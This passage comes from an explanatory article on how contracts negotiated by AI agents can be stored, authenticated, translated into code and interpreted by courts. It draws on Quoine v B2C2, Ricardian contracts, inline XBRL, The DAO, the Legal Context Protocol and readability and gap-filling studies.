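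How much the companies could retrieve depends on how the cache was made. If the model computed it from a prose contract, the token-by-token search that Luo and colleagues tested could recover nearly all of the wording. That is probably enough to make the cache retrievable in perceivable form as long as the model still exists. But the companies could have saved the 50 kilobytes of text instead of storing a 17-gigabyte cache and running an attack on it to recover the wording.

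If the cache also contains latent steps, as in LatentMAS, those steps were never in words, so there is no wording to recover. If the companies loaded the cache and asked the model what happens on the ninth day, the answer could change with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings or the hardware. Answers that vary this way probably would not count as accurate reproduction under E-SIGN.

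The companies could instead convert the cache to text before the model is retired. The 1996 Model Law allows this for records that people must keep by law, if someone can show that the new format represents the information accurately. Latent steps have no original text to compare with the conversion, so both companies would have to approve the wording. They would in effect be negotiating the contract again, possibly after the machines had been delivered late.

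Congress addressed a milder version of this problem in E-SIGN, enacted in 2000. A business that sends consumers legally required information electronically must first tell them what hardware and software they need. If it later changes those requirements so that a consumer may be unable to open or keep future records, it must explain the change and let the consumer withdraw consent without a fee. The supply deal isn't a consumer contract, but the companies could likewise require notice before either side retires software that the other needs to read the agreement.

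### Assent when two programs make the contract

A contract also needs agreement. When both negotiators are programs, US statutes largely settle who agrees for the purpose of forming a contract. Under section 14 of UETA, which 49 states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An official comment explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine".

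According to a document from the Alaska Legislature, however, UETA is not a general contracting statute and leaves the substantive rules of contract law alone. Under one of those rules, a party can sometimes escape a contract if it made a serious mistake about a term and the other side knew about it, but a program doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017 a fault cut off price data at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's trading program had a fallback price for such cases, and other customers' accounts automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it.

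The court held that the programs had formed contracts although neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or on what terms. It relied partly on an English case about a car park's ticket machine, where the owner makes an offer by having the machine ready to take money. On the mistake, the court reasoned in three steps:

1. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. They could do only what their programmers had set them to do, so the programmer's knowledge counts.
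2. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms. Someone who discovers a mistake and lets the program run in order to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent at the start.
3. The court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that.

B2C2 won on this test. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) records that four of the five judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Two academic critics of the trial decision, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer needs to have foreseen only the type of mistake,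 not its details.

The reasoning fits negotiating agents less well, because no programmer decides in advance which offers a language model will accept. The closest substitute for the programmer is probably the person who wrote the agent's instructions. Suppose the seller's agent mistakenly offers the machines at $2,000 each instead of $20,000, and the buyer's agent accepts. If the purchasing manager had told the buyer's agent to accept any price up to $21,500, that instruction wouldn't suggest a plan to exploit mistakes, and under *Quoine* the seller might have to deliver. If the manager had told it to accept at once whenever the seller misplaced a decimal point, the seller would have a good defence.

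UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the matter to judges. They included an optional Article 8, which resembles the dissent more than the majority. Under it, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. A price of $2,000 for a $20,000 machine would probably qualify, whatever the manager's instructions were.

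The majority also pointed out that the parties in *Quoine* hadn't bargained for a right to review or confirm the trades. The companies in the supply deal can secure that right by agreeing in advance that no contract exists until a named person on each side confirms it. This would prevent most disputes about what the agents knew, but the people confirming the contract have to be able to read what the agents agreed.

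#### Can a language model agree to anything?

Toomey (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*. Common-law courts usually decide whether people agreed by looking at what they said and did, not what they privately thought. Taken literally, this "objective" theory would let two language models form a contract by exchanging the right words. Toomey considers that result absurd and concludes that the literal reading must be wrong. In his view, courts look at outward signs because these are good evidence of what people intended. Models have no intentions, so their words may not mean anything, and the usual reasons for enforcing promises don't apply to them.

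Replying in *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman agrees with much of the theory but thinks it misses the cases courts will see. Real agents act for companies, and UETA already treats an agent's actions as those of the company that deployed it. Hoffman also sees good reasons to enforce deals made by agents. A supplier may have shipped goods in reliance on one, and a company that could escape a deal by blaming its agent would have little reason to deploy agents carefully.

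*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) rejects the premise that legal intent depends on an inner mental state. It argues that courts have always inferred or imputed intent to allocate responsibility, and that they can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies in the same way. *Contracting by Agent*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, similarly argues that a court can decide whether a person is bound without deciding whether a machine has intentions. The firm considers it harder to determine when acceptance happened, since an agent takes several steps across several systems to do what a person does with one click.

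According to Hoffman, Toomey accepts that two people can agree to be bound by a model's output, in which case a court enforces the people's agreement. EDI users sign trading partner agreements that do this, so the supply deal could probably satisfy even Toomey if people signed one first. Hoffman objects that in many disputes someone will have authorised the agent but not the particular transaction. Given section 14, a US company would be unwise to rely on the defence that its agent couldn't intend anything.

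Toomey's doubt about meaning is more persuasive for latent messages than for prose. When an agent writes "10.5% for every 2 days", the words have a conventional meaning in English, whether or not the model intended it, and both companies can be held to that meaning. Hidden states have no conventional meaning outside the model, so if the agents' intentions don't count either, a court has very little left to enforce.

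The same gap affects the rule that a company can't escape a contract by saying it never read it. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* identifies four ways courts determine what parties intended, one of which relies on the written text. According to an abstract on LexBlog, this approach rests on duties to write and to read, under which a party that doesn't read the other side's document is more at fault than the party that put its terms in writing. The buyer's officers may never look at page 30 of a prose agreement, but it is fair to bind them to it because they could have read it. That reason would not apply if page 30 were a KV cache, which they could not have read.

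## Drafting a contract that people and software can both use

The buyer's officers can read page 30 of a prose agreement, but somebody has to turn "10.5% for every 2 days" into an instruction before their payment software can act on it. The companies have to decide where that conversion happens and who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

### Four ways to write the late-delivery clause

If the agreement is only prose, a person or an agent reads the clause and works out the amount each time money falls due. There is no second version to contradict the text. This design probably takes the least work for one contract with one late delivery, but it takes a lot of work for a company with ten thousand orders a month.

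If the agreement is prose with data fields, the drafter also labels the values that software needs, such as the rate, the period and the cap. Software can then read them without interpreting a sentence. The fields don't include the penalty formula, so two companies with identical fields can calculate different penalties.

Linking the prose to code also supplies the formula, as in the Accord Project's late-delivery template. Both companies run the same program and get the same answer, but the deal now has two versions, one in prose and one in code, and the earlier examples showed how easily they diverge.

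A contract written only in code avoids that problem because it has no prose. It may well be valid, but officers who don't program would be approving terms they can't read. For the supply deal, the practical choice is between fields and linked code, and both need some way to tie the text to what the software does.

### Ricardian contracts and content hashes

In *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About*, Grigg recalls learning in a finance class in early 1995 about the zero-coupon bond, a promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. Describing a real bond takes more than the three or four data fields that would seem enough, because, as Grigg argues in *The Ricardian Contract* (2004), the bond also has to provide for events such as a takeover of its issuer. A single field for "hostile or friendly takeover" wouldn't stay adequate as regulations changed, and most such fields would end up containing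 legal text anyway.

Grigg's solution was to make the contract itself the data file. A Ricardian contract is a single plain text file that the issuer signs digitally. People can read and print it like a paper contract, and software can use its labelled sections to look up values as it would in a database.

The payment system then identifies the contract by its content hash, the same kind of fingerprint that Agora's agents use for their protocol documents. In the supply deal, this would work as follows:

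1. Both companies sign the final file and compute its hash.
2. The buyer pays $200,000. The payment record contains the hash next to the amount, and the buyer signs the record.
3. Months later, the seller produces a version of the agreement with a cap of 25% instead of 55%. Its hash differs from the one in the payment record, so the buyer can show that it paid under another text.
4. If the seller alters the hash in the record, the buyer's signature no longer matches the record.

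Grigg calls it "frog-boiling" when the stronger party gradually rewrites the terms. The hash prevents this, and it also prevents the buyer from rewriting them.

A hash is computed from the exact bytes of a file. Opening the agreement in a word processor and saving it again can change the hash even if the wording stays the same, so both companies have to keep the original file. They also need a secure hash function. Grigg's paper uses SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Newer systems generally use SHA-256.

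Grigg wanted the document to be the beginning and end of any dispute, a principle he calls the "rule of one contract". Even so, one file can state the same term twice. If the clause gives the penalty as 10.5% and a section for software at the end of the file gives it as 9.5%, the hash will match, but the companies could still dispute which penalty applies.

### One file or two: the SEC's experience

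The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt with a similar problem in company accounts. Under a 2009 rule, companies had to file their financial statements twice, once as a document for people and once as an exhibit in XBRL, a format that labels each figure for software. They also had to post the XBRL file on their own websites. Mutual funds could file the machine-readable version of their risk and return summaries up to 15 business days after the related document took effect, so people could have a summary for up to three weeks before software could read it.

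The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) records complaints about the cost and quality of XBRL files, along with recurring data problems found by the Commission's staff. Other observers thought quality was improving and costs were falling. The 2018 rule put the labels inside the readable document, so companies no longer had to make a separate XBRL filing (Securities Law Blog, *SEC Adopts Inline XBRL*). It also ended the 15-day period funds had for submitting their XBRL files and the requirement to post copies on websites. XBRL US (2018), the standard's American trade body, welcomed the change. The SEC phased in the rule over three years.

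The SEC said that the new format "may" reduce preparation time, simplify review and improve the data. That was a forecast, so it is only moderate evidence for using one file. The reasoning behind it carries over well to contracts, however. With two files, someone can correct a figure in one and forget the other. A late-delivery clause with labels in the text would look something like this:

```
The Seller pays <f name="penalty_percent">10.5</f>% of the value of
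the late equipment for every <f name="per_days">2</f> days of delay,
up to <f name="cap_percent">55</f>%.
```

A person sees an ordinary sentence on the screen, and software reads the three labelled values. Changing 10.5 to 9.5 changes the number for both the person and the software.

The labels can still be wrong. If the drafter swapped `penalty_percent` and `cap_percent`, the sentence would read correctly, but the software would never charge more than 10.5% in total, however late the machines were. Inline XBRL also allows values that a browser doesn't display. Though a minor convenience in company accounts, these hidden values are a serious risk in a contract drafted by an opponent. Before signing, each company should use its own software to list every label and value in the file, including hidden ones, and have somebody compare the list with the text.

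### Linking the text to a program: ClawBank and Shodai

Labels give the software its inputs, but the companies may also want to share the program that acts on them. On 18 June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced what they called the first Ricardian contract signed by AI agents. ClawBank sets up companies and bank accounts for agents. Shodai turns agreements into programs that change state as the parties supply inputs. The programs keep a signed history that Shodai says both people and agents can inspect.

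The best account of the two agents' contract is Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, which relies on what the companies told it. The agents negotiated the scope of work, price, deadlines and acceptance terms. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a Shodai smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can control payments. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, says the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. They agreed on the sale of a logo, with a single milestone.

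*ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, a repost of the announcement, adds that the agents negotiated in plain language. iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) describes them as ClawBank's, so one company seems to have supplied both sides, as Luminance did in its demonstration.

Grigg's definition requires a single document, but ClawBank's agents signed one document and linked it to a separate program. Their agreement is therefore closer to the Accord Project's design. The text and the program could disagree, and the sale of one logo with one milestone barely tests what would happen if they did.

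### What happened when code prevailed: The DAO

Investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in 2016. Under its terms, quoted in *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021), the agreement was whatever the code contained, no other document could add to it, and any explanation was "merely offered for educational purposes".

Within weeks, one participant found a fault in the part of the code that let members withdraw their money. Roughly, the program paid a departing member before it reduced that member's balance. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another, and because the balance hadn't changed yet, The DAO paid again. The attacker took about $50 million of other people's money.

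Some commentators called this theft. Others argued that the withdrawals were valid under The DAO's own terms because the code permitted them. After a bitter debate, most of the people running Ethereum's software abandoned the rule that nothing could override the code, which had become very expensive to keep. They adopted an update that removed The DAO's code from the ledger and returned the money to most investors.

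No court is known to have decided a claim over the withdrawals. Hinkes doubts that a court would simply have enforced the code, because members used an interface that hid it and nobody asked them to read it. A court would more likely have looked at everything the promoters told investors. Hinkes draws a comparison with a Delaware case about errors in an indenture, the formal contract behind a bond. The court found that the indenture could be corrected to match the marketing documents buyers had relied on, which is the reverse of what The DAO's terms provided.

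Two companies with a supply agreement can't ask the operators of a blockchain to rescue them. If they had agreed that the Accord Project's program prevails over its clause, a buyer whose machines came one day late could run the program a month afterwards and collect $110,000, even though the clause allows at most $21,000.

Later ventures were more careful. MetaCartel Ventures, an investment fund organised as a Delaware company, adopted a policy that Hinkes summarises as "code is law, except". Members agree to presume that the code's results are correct and promise not to sue over them. The exceptions cover listed malfunctions, most of which go to an internal dispute process, and cases where the promise not to sue would be illegal. A member can still go to court over a malfunction that involves fraud or wilful misconduct.

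Hinkes concludes that no such clause can prevent a lawsuit, though it can make suing less attractive. The agreements behind EDI required less. Users promised not to deny that a contract existed merely because computers had made it, without agreeing to accept whatever the computers calculated. Hinkes found little evidence that anyone ever challenged these agreements successfully in court.

### Proving which terms applied: the Legal Context Protocol

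Agents that buy from many sellers also need to find the terms before they can follow them. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched an open standard for this, with contributors including Google, IBM and Circle. American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* and the draft standard describe a process that would work like this for the buyer's agent:

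1. The seller places a small discovery file at a fixed address on its website, so that every agent knows where to look.
2. The discovery file links to the terms file, which has to be a separate file that anyone with access can download.
3. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their SHA-256 hash and compares it with the fingerprint that the seller quoted for this transaction.
4. If the two match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays. The fingerprint goes into the record with the payment, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms.
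5. In a dispute, either side computes the hash again from its copy and checks it against the payment record.

This is Grigg's link between contract and payment, adapted for sellers that the buyer has never dealt with. It is useful because it settles arguments about whose copy is genuine. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, says in its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that she worries more about faked documents than faked videos, since almost every dispute depends on some document. The Association also says the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable, correct a model's mistakes, or settle whether an agent had authority to buy.

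The minimum version proves less than those five steps suggest. In version 1.4 of the draft, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only the link to the terms. The fingerprint, or hash, is optional, though an earlier draft, Agent Legal Context's *Discovery*, required it. At the lowest of the four trust levels in the Legal Context Protocol overview, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has consented to them. If the seller changed the file the next day, no hash would show what the agent had agreed to.

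The draft also accepts terms in any format, including PDF, Word, plain text and JSON, a common format for structured data. The example in Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, the level for complex, high-value deals, uses a JSON terms file. It has short human-readable fields for the dispute method and jurisdiction, but nothing guarantees that a person can read the rest. The rule would allow a 1.3-gigabyte KV cache, which a person can't read, as long as the buyer could download it.

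The draft's sample fingerprint is the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!", a phrase programmers use for testing, so a terms file containing only that phrase would pass the check.

The draft predates the launch, so a company planning to rely on the protocol should check the current specification. *The Legal Context Protocol*, a description of the launched version by the software vendor Quicklizard, still lists one required field and no required cryptography. The buyer can go beyond the standard by telling its agent to deal only with sellers that publish a fingerprint and terms in readable prose.

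### Asking a model to explain the contract later

One could reasonably argue that the companies don't need to store prose at all. If a model can explain any machine record, they could keep only fields and code, and anyone could ask the model what page 30 means. It could give the purchasing manager two sentences, a judge a full account, and a subsidiary in Mexico an explanation in Spanish. An explanation written for one reader may well be clearer than a clause written for everybody. The companies also wouldn't have to keep a prose version up to date or worry about it contradicting the code.

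Software can already turn simple records into readable text. The SEC's filing system converted XBRL exhibits into readable pages that investors could open with a button. The companies could similarly use a fixed template to turn `penalty_percent: 10.5` into a sentence. If both approve the template and record its hash, the same fields will always produce the same words. But somebody has to write the template, and a lawyer who writes it is drafting the contract clause.

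A language model can produce different words each time it explains the same field. The seller's model might give the reading of `per_days: 2` that leads to $84,000 for the nine-day delay, while the buyer's model might give the one that leads to $105,000. The field allows both readings. Each company will show the court the explanation it prefers, and someone will still have to decide which one is binding.

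Godin (2026), in *Have your AI call my AI*, suggests a way to find such differences sooner. The parties describe their deal in plain English, their AIs work out the written agreement, and each AI's interpretation is added to the contract as an appendix. Comparing interpretations before signing is a good idea, since the companies would discover their disagreement about the ninth day while it was still easy to fix. Leaving both interpretations in the contract is riskier, because any disagreement between them would remain there unresolved.

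The companies can keep most of the benefits by having a model write the explanation before they sign. People on both sides correct and approve it, and the companies store it as part of the contract. The explanation takes up about 50 kilobytes. Afterwards anyone can ask any model for a simpler version, as long as the contract provides that these later explanations have no legal effect.

### How accurate a translation has to be

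Whether the companies start from prose or code, they depend on a translation between the two. Few measurements of how accurate such translations are for commercial contracts appear to have been published, and a figure from other companies' contracts might not apply to theirs. In one example, the Accord Project's late-delivery program, specialists in such templates translated a single clause by hand, and the result departed from the text in three places.

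Small error rates add up over a whole agreement. Suppose it has 50 terms that software acts on, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 50 are right is

accuracy per term ^ 50

which is 61% if each translation is right 99% of the time, and 95% if each is right 99.9% of the time. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred terms would therefore leave a faulty program in about two contracts out of five.

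The way one counts mistakes also matters. Scores for similarity in meaning would barely change if "more than 30 days" became "30 days or more". Translating the code back into prose and comparing it with the original is a more demanding test, but it can also miss errors. For example, the late-delivery code charges in proportion to the delay, but a model could easily describe it as "10.5% for every 2 days", which is the wording of the original clause. The comparison would then show no error, even though the code is narrower than the clause.

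A better test is to run the program on specific cases and compare the results with what the text requires. The companies need to choose those cases deliberately, because contract errors tend to occur near the limits of what a rule covers.

### A clause and a program that disagree on day 30

Suppose the agreement also has a payment term:

> The Buyer pays each invoice within 30 days after receiving it. If the Buyer pays late, it also pays a fee of 2% of the invoice.

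For the $200,000 invoice, someone implements the fee like this:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days >= 30:
        return 4000
    return 0
```

The buyer receives the invoice on 1 June 2027 and pays on 1 July. The usual way of counting leaves out the day of receipt, so 1 July is the 30th day and the payment is on time. The program still charges $4,000, because its author wrote "30 or more" where the clause requires "more than 30".

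To find the error, a lawyer who hasn't seen the code works out from the clause what the buyer owes on the day before the limit, on the limit and on the day after. A short program then compares those answers with the code's:

```
expected = {29: 0, 30: 0, 31: 4000}
for days, fee in expected.items():
    if late_fee(days) != fee:
        print(days, late_fee(days), fee)
```

It prints `30 4000 0`, meaning that the code charges $4,000 on day 30, when the clause sets no charge. Replacing `>=` with `>` fixes it. The companies needed only three well-chosen cases to find this error. If they had picked delays at random between 1 and 365 days, they would have needed 1,092 tests for a 95% chance of trying day 30.

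Writing the expected answers also exposes gaps in the prose. If a buyer in Los Angeles pays at 6 p.m. on 1 July, a server that runs on Coordinated Universal Time records the payment at 1 a.m. on 2 July and counts 31 days. And if the invoice arrives on 4 June, the 30th day is 4 July 2027, which is a Sunday and a public holiday. The lawyer can't fill in the expected fee for either case, because the clause doesn't settle it. The negotiators could change the first sentence to this:

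> The Buyer pays each invoice by the end of the 30th day after the day it receives the invoice, in the Buyer's local time. If banks in the Buyer's city are closed on that day, the Buyer may pay on the next day they are open.

They can then attach the test cases to the contract, where a judge can read them and software can run them:

| Invoice received | Buyer pays (local time) | Fee |
|---|---|---|
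| 1 June 2027 | 1 July, 6 p.m. | None |
| 1 June 2027 | 2 July | $4,000 |
| 4 June 2027 | 6 July | None |
| 4 June 2027 | 7 July | $4,000 |

The third row is there because the holiday falls on a Sunday, so banks also close on Monday 5 July. A program that skips only weekends would charge the buyer for paying on Tuesday.

Tests reduce the number of disagreements but won't catch all of them, so the contract should also name its controlling text, the version that prevails when two versions differ:

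> The English text of this agreement, including the examples in Schedule 2, is the controlling text. The data fields and the program identified by the content hash in Schedule 3 carry out the controlling text and do not change it. If they produce a different result, the controlling text prevails. A party that received too much repays the difference by the end of the tenth day after the day either party gives notice of the error.

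The repayment sentence matters because the program may move the money before anyone notices. If the companies use a smart contract, they should also include a way to pause it, since developers generally can't correct the code once it is running on a blockchain.

The parties could reasonably make the code the controlling text for frequent small purchases, where a wrong result costs a few dollars and both sides have tested the program. For a $200,000 order, prose is safer because the people who approve the deal can check it.

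However, giving the prose priority can't settle a dispute if the prose allows several readings. The companies could add a sentence: "If the controlling text allows more than one reading, and the program's result follows from one of them, that reading applies." They might then argue about whether the text is ambiguous, but a result that the text doesn't allow would never apply. With that sentence, the seller would owe $94,500 for the ninth day even under the original late-delivery clause. A buyer who ran the program a month after a one-day delay still couldn't keep the $110,000, because no reading of the clause allows it.

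## Whether readable text helps when contracts go unread or are disputed

Most people don't read the contracts they accept, and many couldn't understand them if they tried. If nobody will read the prose, the buyer and seller could reasonably ask why they should pay lawyers to write it.

### How many people read the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. In the 2009 version of the study, even one second on the page counted as opening the agreement.

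Some economists argue that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else. A seller that can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer both the same terms, so it will offer good terms if enough buyers check. In one well-known numerical example, about a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues measured a share of informed buyers over 150 times smaller. They estimated that a software seller would do better to lose all of its informed buyers than to add free maintenance and support to its contract. They noted that concern for reputation might still restrain sellers.

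Making the terms more visible doesn't seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

These shoppers were buying software online, whereas a company that spends $200,000 on machines usually has a lawyer check the contract. But even some of the world's highest-paid lawyers do deals worth tens of billions of dollars using language they don't understand, according to the blog post *Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* (2026).

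### Why contracts are hard to follow

US courts routinely hold consumers to terms they haven't read, while suppliers generally have no duty to make those terms readable. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, scored the sign-up agreements of 500 popular US websites, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. One of their two tests was the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means an easier text:

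score = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Of 500 website sign-up contracts, 498 scored below the recommended readability level for consumer information, according to ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds*. Understanding them took more than 14 years of education on average, while the usual advice is to write for an eighth-grade reader.

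The formula is crude, though, because it doesn't account for word order. "Part of a day counts as a whole day", from the late-delivery clause, has nine words and nine syllables. It scores 113, which is extremely easy, and would score the same with the words in reverse order.

Other samples give different results. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* found college-level writing in the contracts of the largest US retailers, technology companies, banks and card issuers. But a 2024 analysis of two million agreements by the law professor Yonathan Arbel, cited in Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found that the median consumer contract had about the same readability score as a daily news article. The difference may be that the biggest companies' terms are harder to read than most.

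Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, looked at grammar and vocabulary instead. In a collection of about 10 million words, contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitalisation and center-embedded clauses than ordinary English did. A center-embedded clause interrupts another clause, so the reader has to remember the first half of a sentence until the second half arrives:

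> The Buyer may, if the Seller, after the Buyer notifies it of a delay, does not deliver within 15 days, end the contract.

The same term is easier to follow in two sentences:

> The Buyer may notify the Seller of a delay. If the Seller does not deliver within 15 days after that, the Buyer may end the contract.

They then tested 108 people on contract excerpts with and without these features. People, including experienced readers, remembered and understood less of the excerpts that had them, and center-embedding hurt memory most. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the load on a reader's memory, which a drafter can reduce without changing the deal.

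Lawyers don't seem to need the difficult style. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that lawyers in a follow-up study preferred plain English and considered it just as enforceable. In *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), people without legal training wrote more convoluted sentences when asked to write laws than when asked to write unofficial texts with equally complex content. The style may signal authority. So some of the inefficiency that people blame on human language comes from legal custom, and the companies can remove it without giving up prose.

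### People who read the contract later

The University of Texas's *Readable Contracts, part 2* cites estimates that up to 9% of contracts lead to a dispute and fewer than 0.1% to a lawsuit. By these rough figures, a company with 10,000 contracts would have up to 900 disputes and fewer than ten lawsuits. This could look like an argument against writing contracts in readable prose, since at least 9,100 of them would never be disputed.

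Nobody knows in advance which 900 will. The companies also need the text for disputes that never reach court, because each side decides what to offer by predicting how a judge would read it. An insurer may want to check the late-delivery clause before it covers the risk. If another company buys the seller, its lawyers will want to know what it has taken on, and the seller's managers from 2027 may have left by then. A regulator may have questions too. None of these people took part in the negotiation or had access to the agents' models, but they can all read 50 kilobytes of prose. Keeping the text readable for them costs little compared with the value of a $200,000 order.

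This argument is weaker for consumers. A customer who loses $60 to an unfair subscription term is unlikely to pay a lawyer to read it, and reading it after the purchase doesn't restore the chance to shop elsewhere. Regulators and consumer groups can help by reading one standard contract on behalf of millions of customers, but poor organisation makes that job harder too. *Messy Contracts* (Benoliel and Becher, 2024) examined the agreements of the 100 most popular websites and found that companies routinely leave out a table of contents and informative headings. Europe's plain-language duties give consumers some protection, but they don't make consumers read their contracts.

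An agent could read the terms for every customer before each purchase, which would spare customers most of the effort of reading. Sellers might then have to compete on terms, though the existing studies don't show whether they would. A company that offers such an agent should first test whether it notices bad terms. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) provides over 7,500 contracts that could be used in such a test. They are based on real contracts, into which researchers inserted ten kinds of contradictions, some with other parts of the same contract and some with the law.

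### How courts read a contract

In the lawsuit over the nine-day delay, the purchasing manager might testify that "every 2 days" meant counting each two-day period as soon as it begins, and the seller's manager might say it meant counting only completed periods. Under the traditional English test, as CPB Law describes it, the court asks what the words would mean to a reasonable person with all the background knowledge available to both parties when they made the contract, so neither manager's private belief decides the case. If every machine seller in the region counts only completed periods and both companies knew it, the seller has a good argument for $84,000.

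Lawyers call this objective interpretation. It requires words that an outsider can read and a shared background for interpreting them. Hidden states provide neither. A compressed dialect like BabelTele would be almost as hard to interpret this way, because no reasonable person in the companies' position would speak it.

Judges also have to apply words that the parties left vague on purpose. Suppose lawyers could list 40 events that might delay the machines and agree on what the seller must do about each, at $300 per event. That would cost $12,000. If requiring only "reasonable efforts" instead creates a 3% chance of a dispute that costs $100,000, the vague phrase costs $3,000 on average. The parties save an average of $9,000 by leaving the details to a court, which would decide them only if a dispute arose and would know what had actually happened.

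A program can't calculate "reasonable" from a formula, but it can pause for a person or a model to interpret the phrase. If the buyer and seller chose the phrase because they couldn't agree about air freight, a court won't find a shared intention on that point.

### The reasonable coder

For contracts written in code, the Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) recommends that courts in England and Wales ask what a reasonable person who knows the programming language would think the code instructs the computer to do, rather than run the code to find its meaning. Slaughter and May (2021) compares the expert who explains the code to a translator who helps a court with a contract in a foreign language, though the judge still decides what the contract means.

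In the Commission's example, a program is supposed to move ten ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bob to Alice every week, but an unexpected upgrade to the programming language makes it move only five in the third week. If the code means whatever the computer does, Bob owed five that week and Alice has no complaint. Under the reasonable-coder test, Alice can argue that the code required ten and that Bob still owes her five.

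The same thing could happen in the supply deal if the seller ran the late-delivery program on Python 2 and paid only $84,000. A reasonable coder in 2027 would probably read `days_late / 2` as four and a half periods, so the buyer could claim the missing $10,500.

The test doesn't help when the code is wrong, because a reasonable coder would read `if days >= 30` as the computer does, charging the late fee on day 30. To recover that $4,000, the buyer needs a clause that gives the prose priority over the code.

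English courts also hold a company to the meaning of a whole document, even if its computer can read only part of it. In a 2021 case that the Commission discusses, a taxpayer named Tooth entered a loss in the wrong box of a tax return and explained this in the comments space. The tax authority's computer could read the boxes but not the comments, and the authority argued that the comments should be ignored when judging the entry. The Supreme Court called this "a very unattractive argument" and read the return as a whole. By the same reasoning, a seller whose software reads only the fields of an offer couldn't safely ignore a sentence next to them. The court made an exception for documents in computer language, which may mean different things to people and machines.

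The reasonable-coder test assumes that the terms are in source code, which people can read. If the parties put them in machine code that even an expert can't read, the Commission says that a court would have to run the code, and it would mean whatever it does. The same reasoning seems to apply to KV caches, though the Commission wasn't considering them. If a contract means whatever a model does with it, nobody can use the contract to show that the model did the wrong thing. The buyer couldn't argue that a payment of $84,000 was $10,500 too small.

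### Recovering a term that is missing

Sometimes the contract doesn't cover the problem, and the court has to decide whether to add a term. Under one English test, the court imagines a bystander suggesting the term during the negotiations. If both parties would have replied "Oh, of course!", the court can treat it as part of the deal. Scholars have long doubted that judges can work out what the parties would have agreed to, and suspect that judges fill gaps with their own preferences.

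Arbel and Hoffman tested how much the rest of a contract reveals about a missing term. They took three real contracts from court files, hid a term in each, and wrote a dispute that the hidden term would settle:

- A performer injured in a fall cancels a concert. The hidden term entitles the booking agency to its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
- One day after hiring a law firm, an injured worker accepts a $60,000 settlement without telling the firm. The hidden term requires the full contingency fee, which at 33.3% is about $20,000.
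- A drinks company forecasts that it will need 110,000 more bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden term lets the manufacturer charge for stock it made because of a forecast.

Readers got the rest of the contract and chose one of four outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six language models, each run 20 times.

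The public chose correctly 55% of the time, the lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88%. Law students scored between the public and the lawyers, but the differences between the human groups weren't statistically significant. The models ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The concert contract says that a cancellation doesn't affect the agency's right to commission. Only 32% of the public chose the correct answer with that sentence in front of them, while the best models were right more than 90% of the time. Experience sometimes led to mistakes. Many lawyers assumed that the drinks company had to pay only for bottles in a signed purchase order, which would be a sensible term but wasn't in the contract.

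In a harder test, people and models that chose correctly had to answer a second question about a detail of the hidden term, such as the price of the bottles. About 26% of people and 54% of model runs got both answers right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Of the 84 model runs that got the first question about the bottles right, none got the price right, and nearly all chose the price stated in another section.

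Arbel and Hoffman then checked where the models' answers came from:

| What the models had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|
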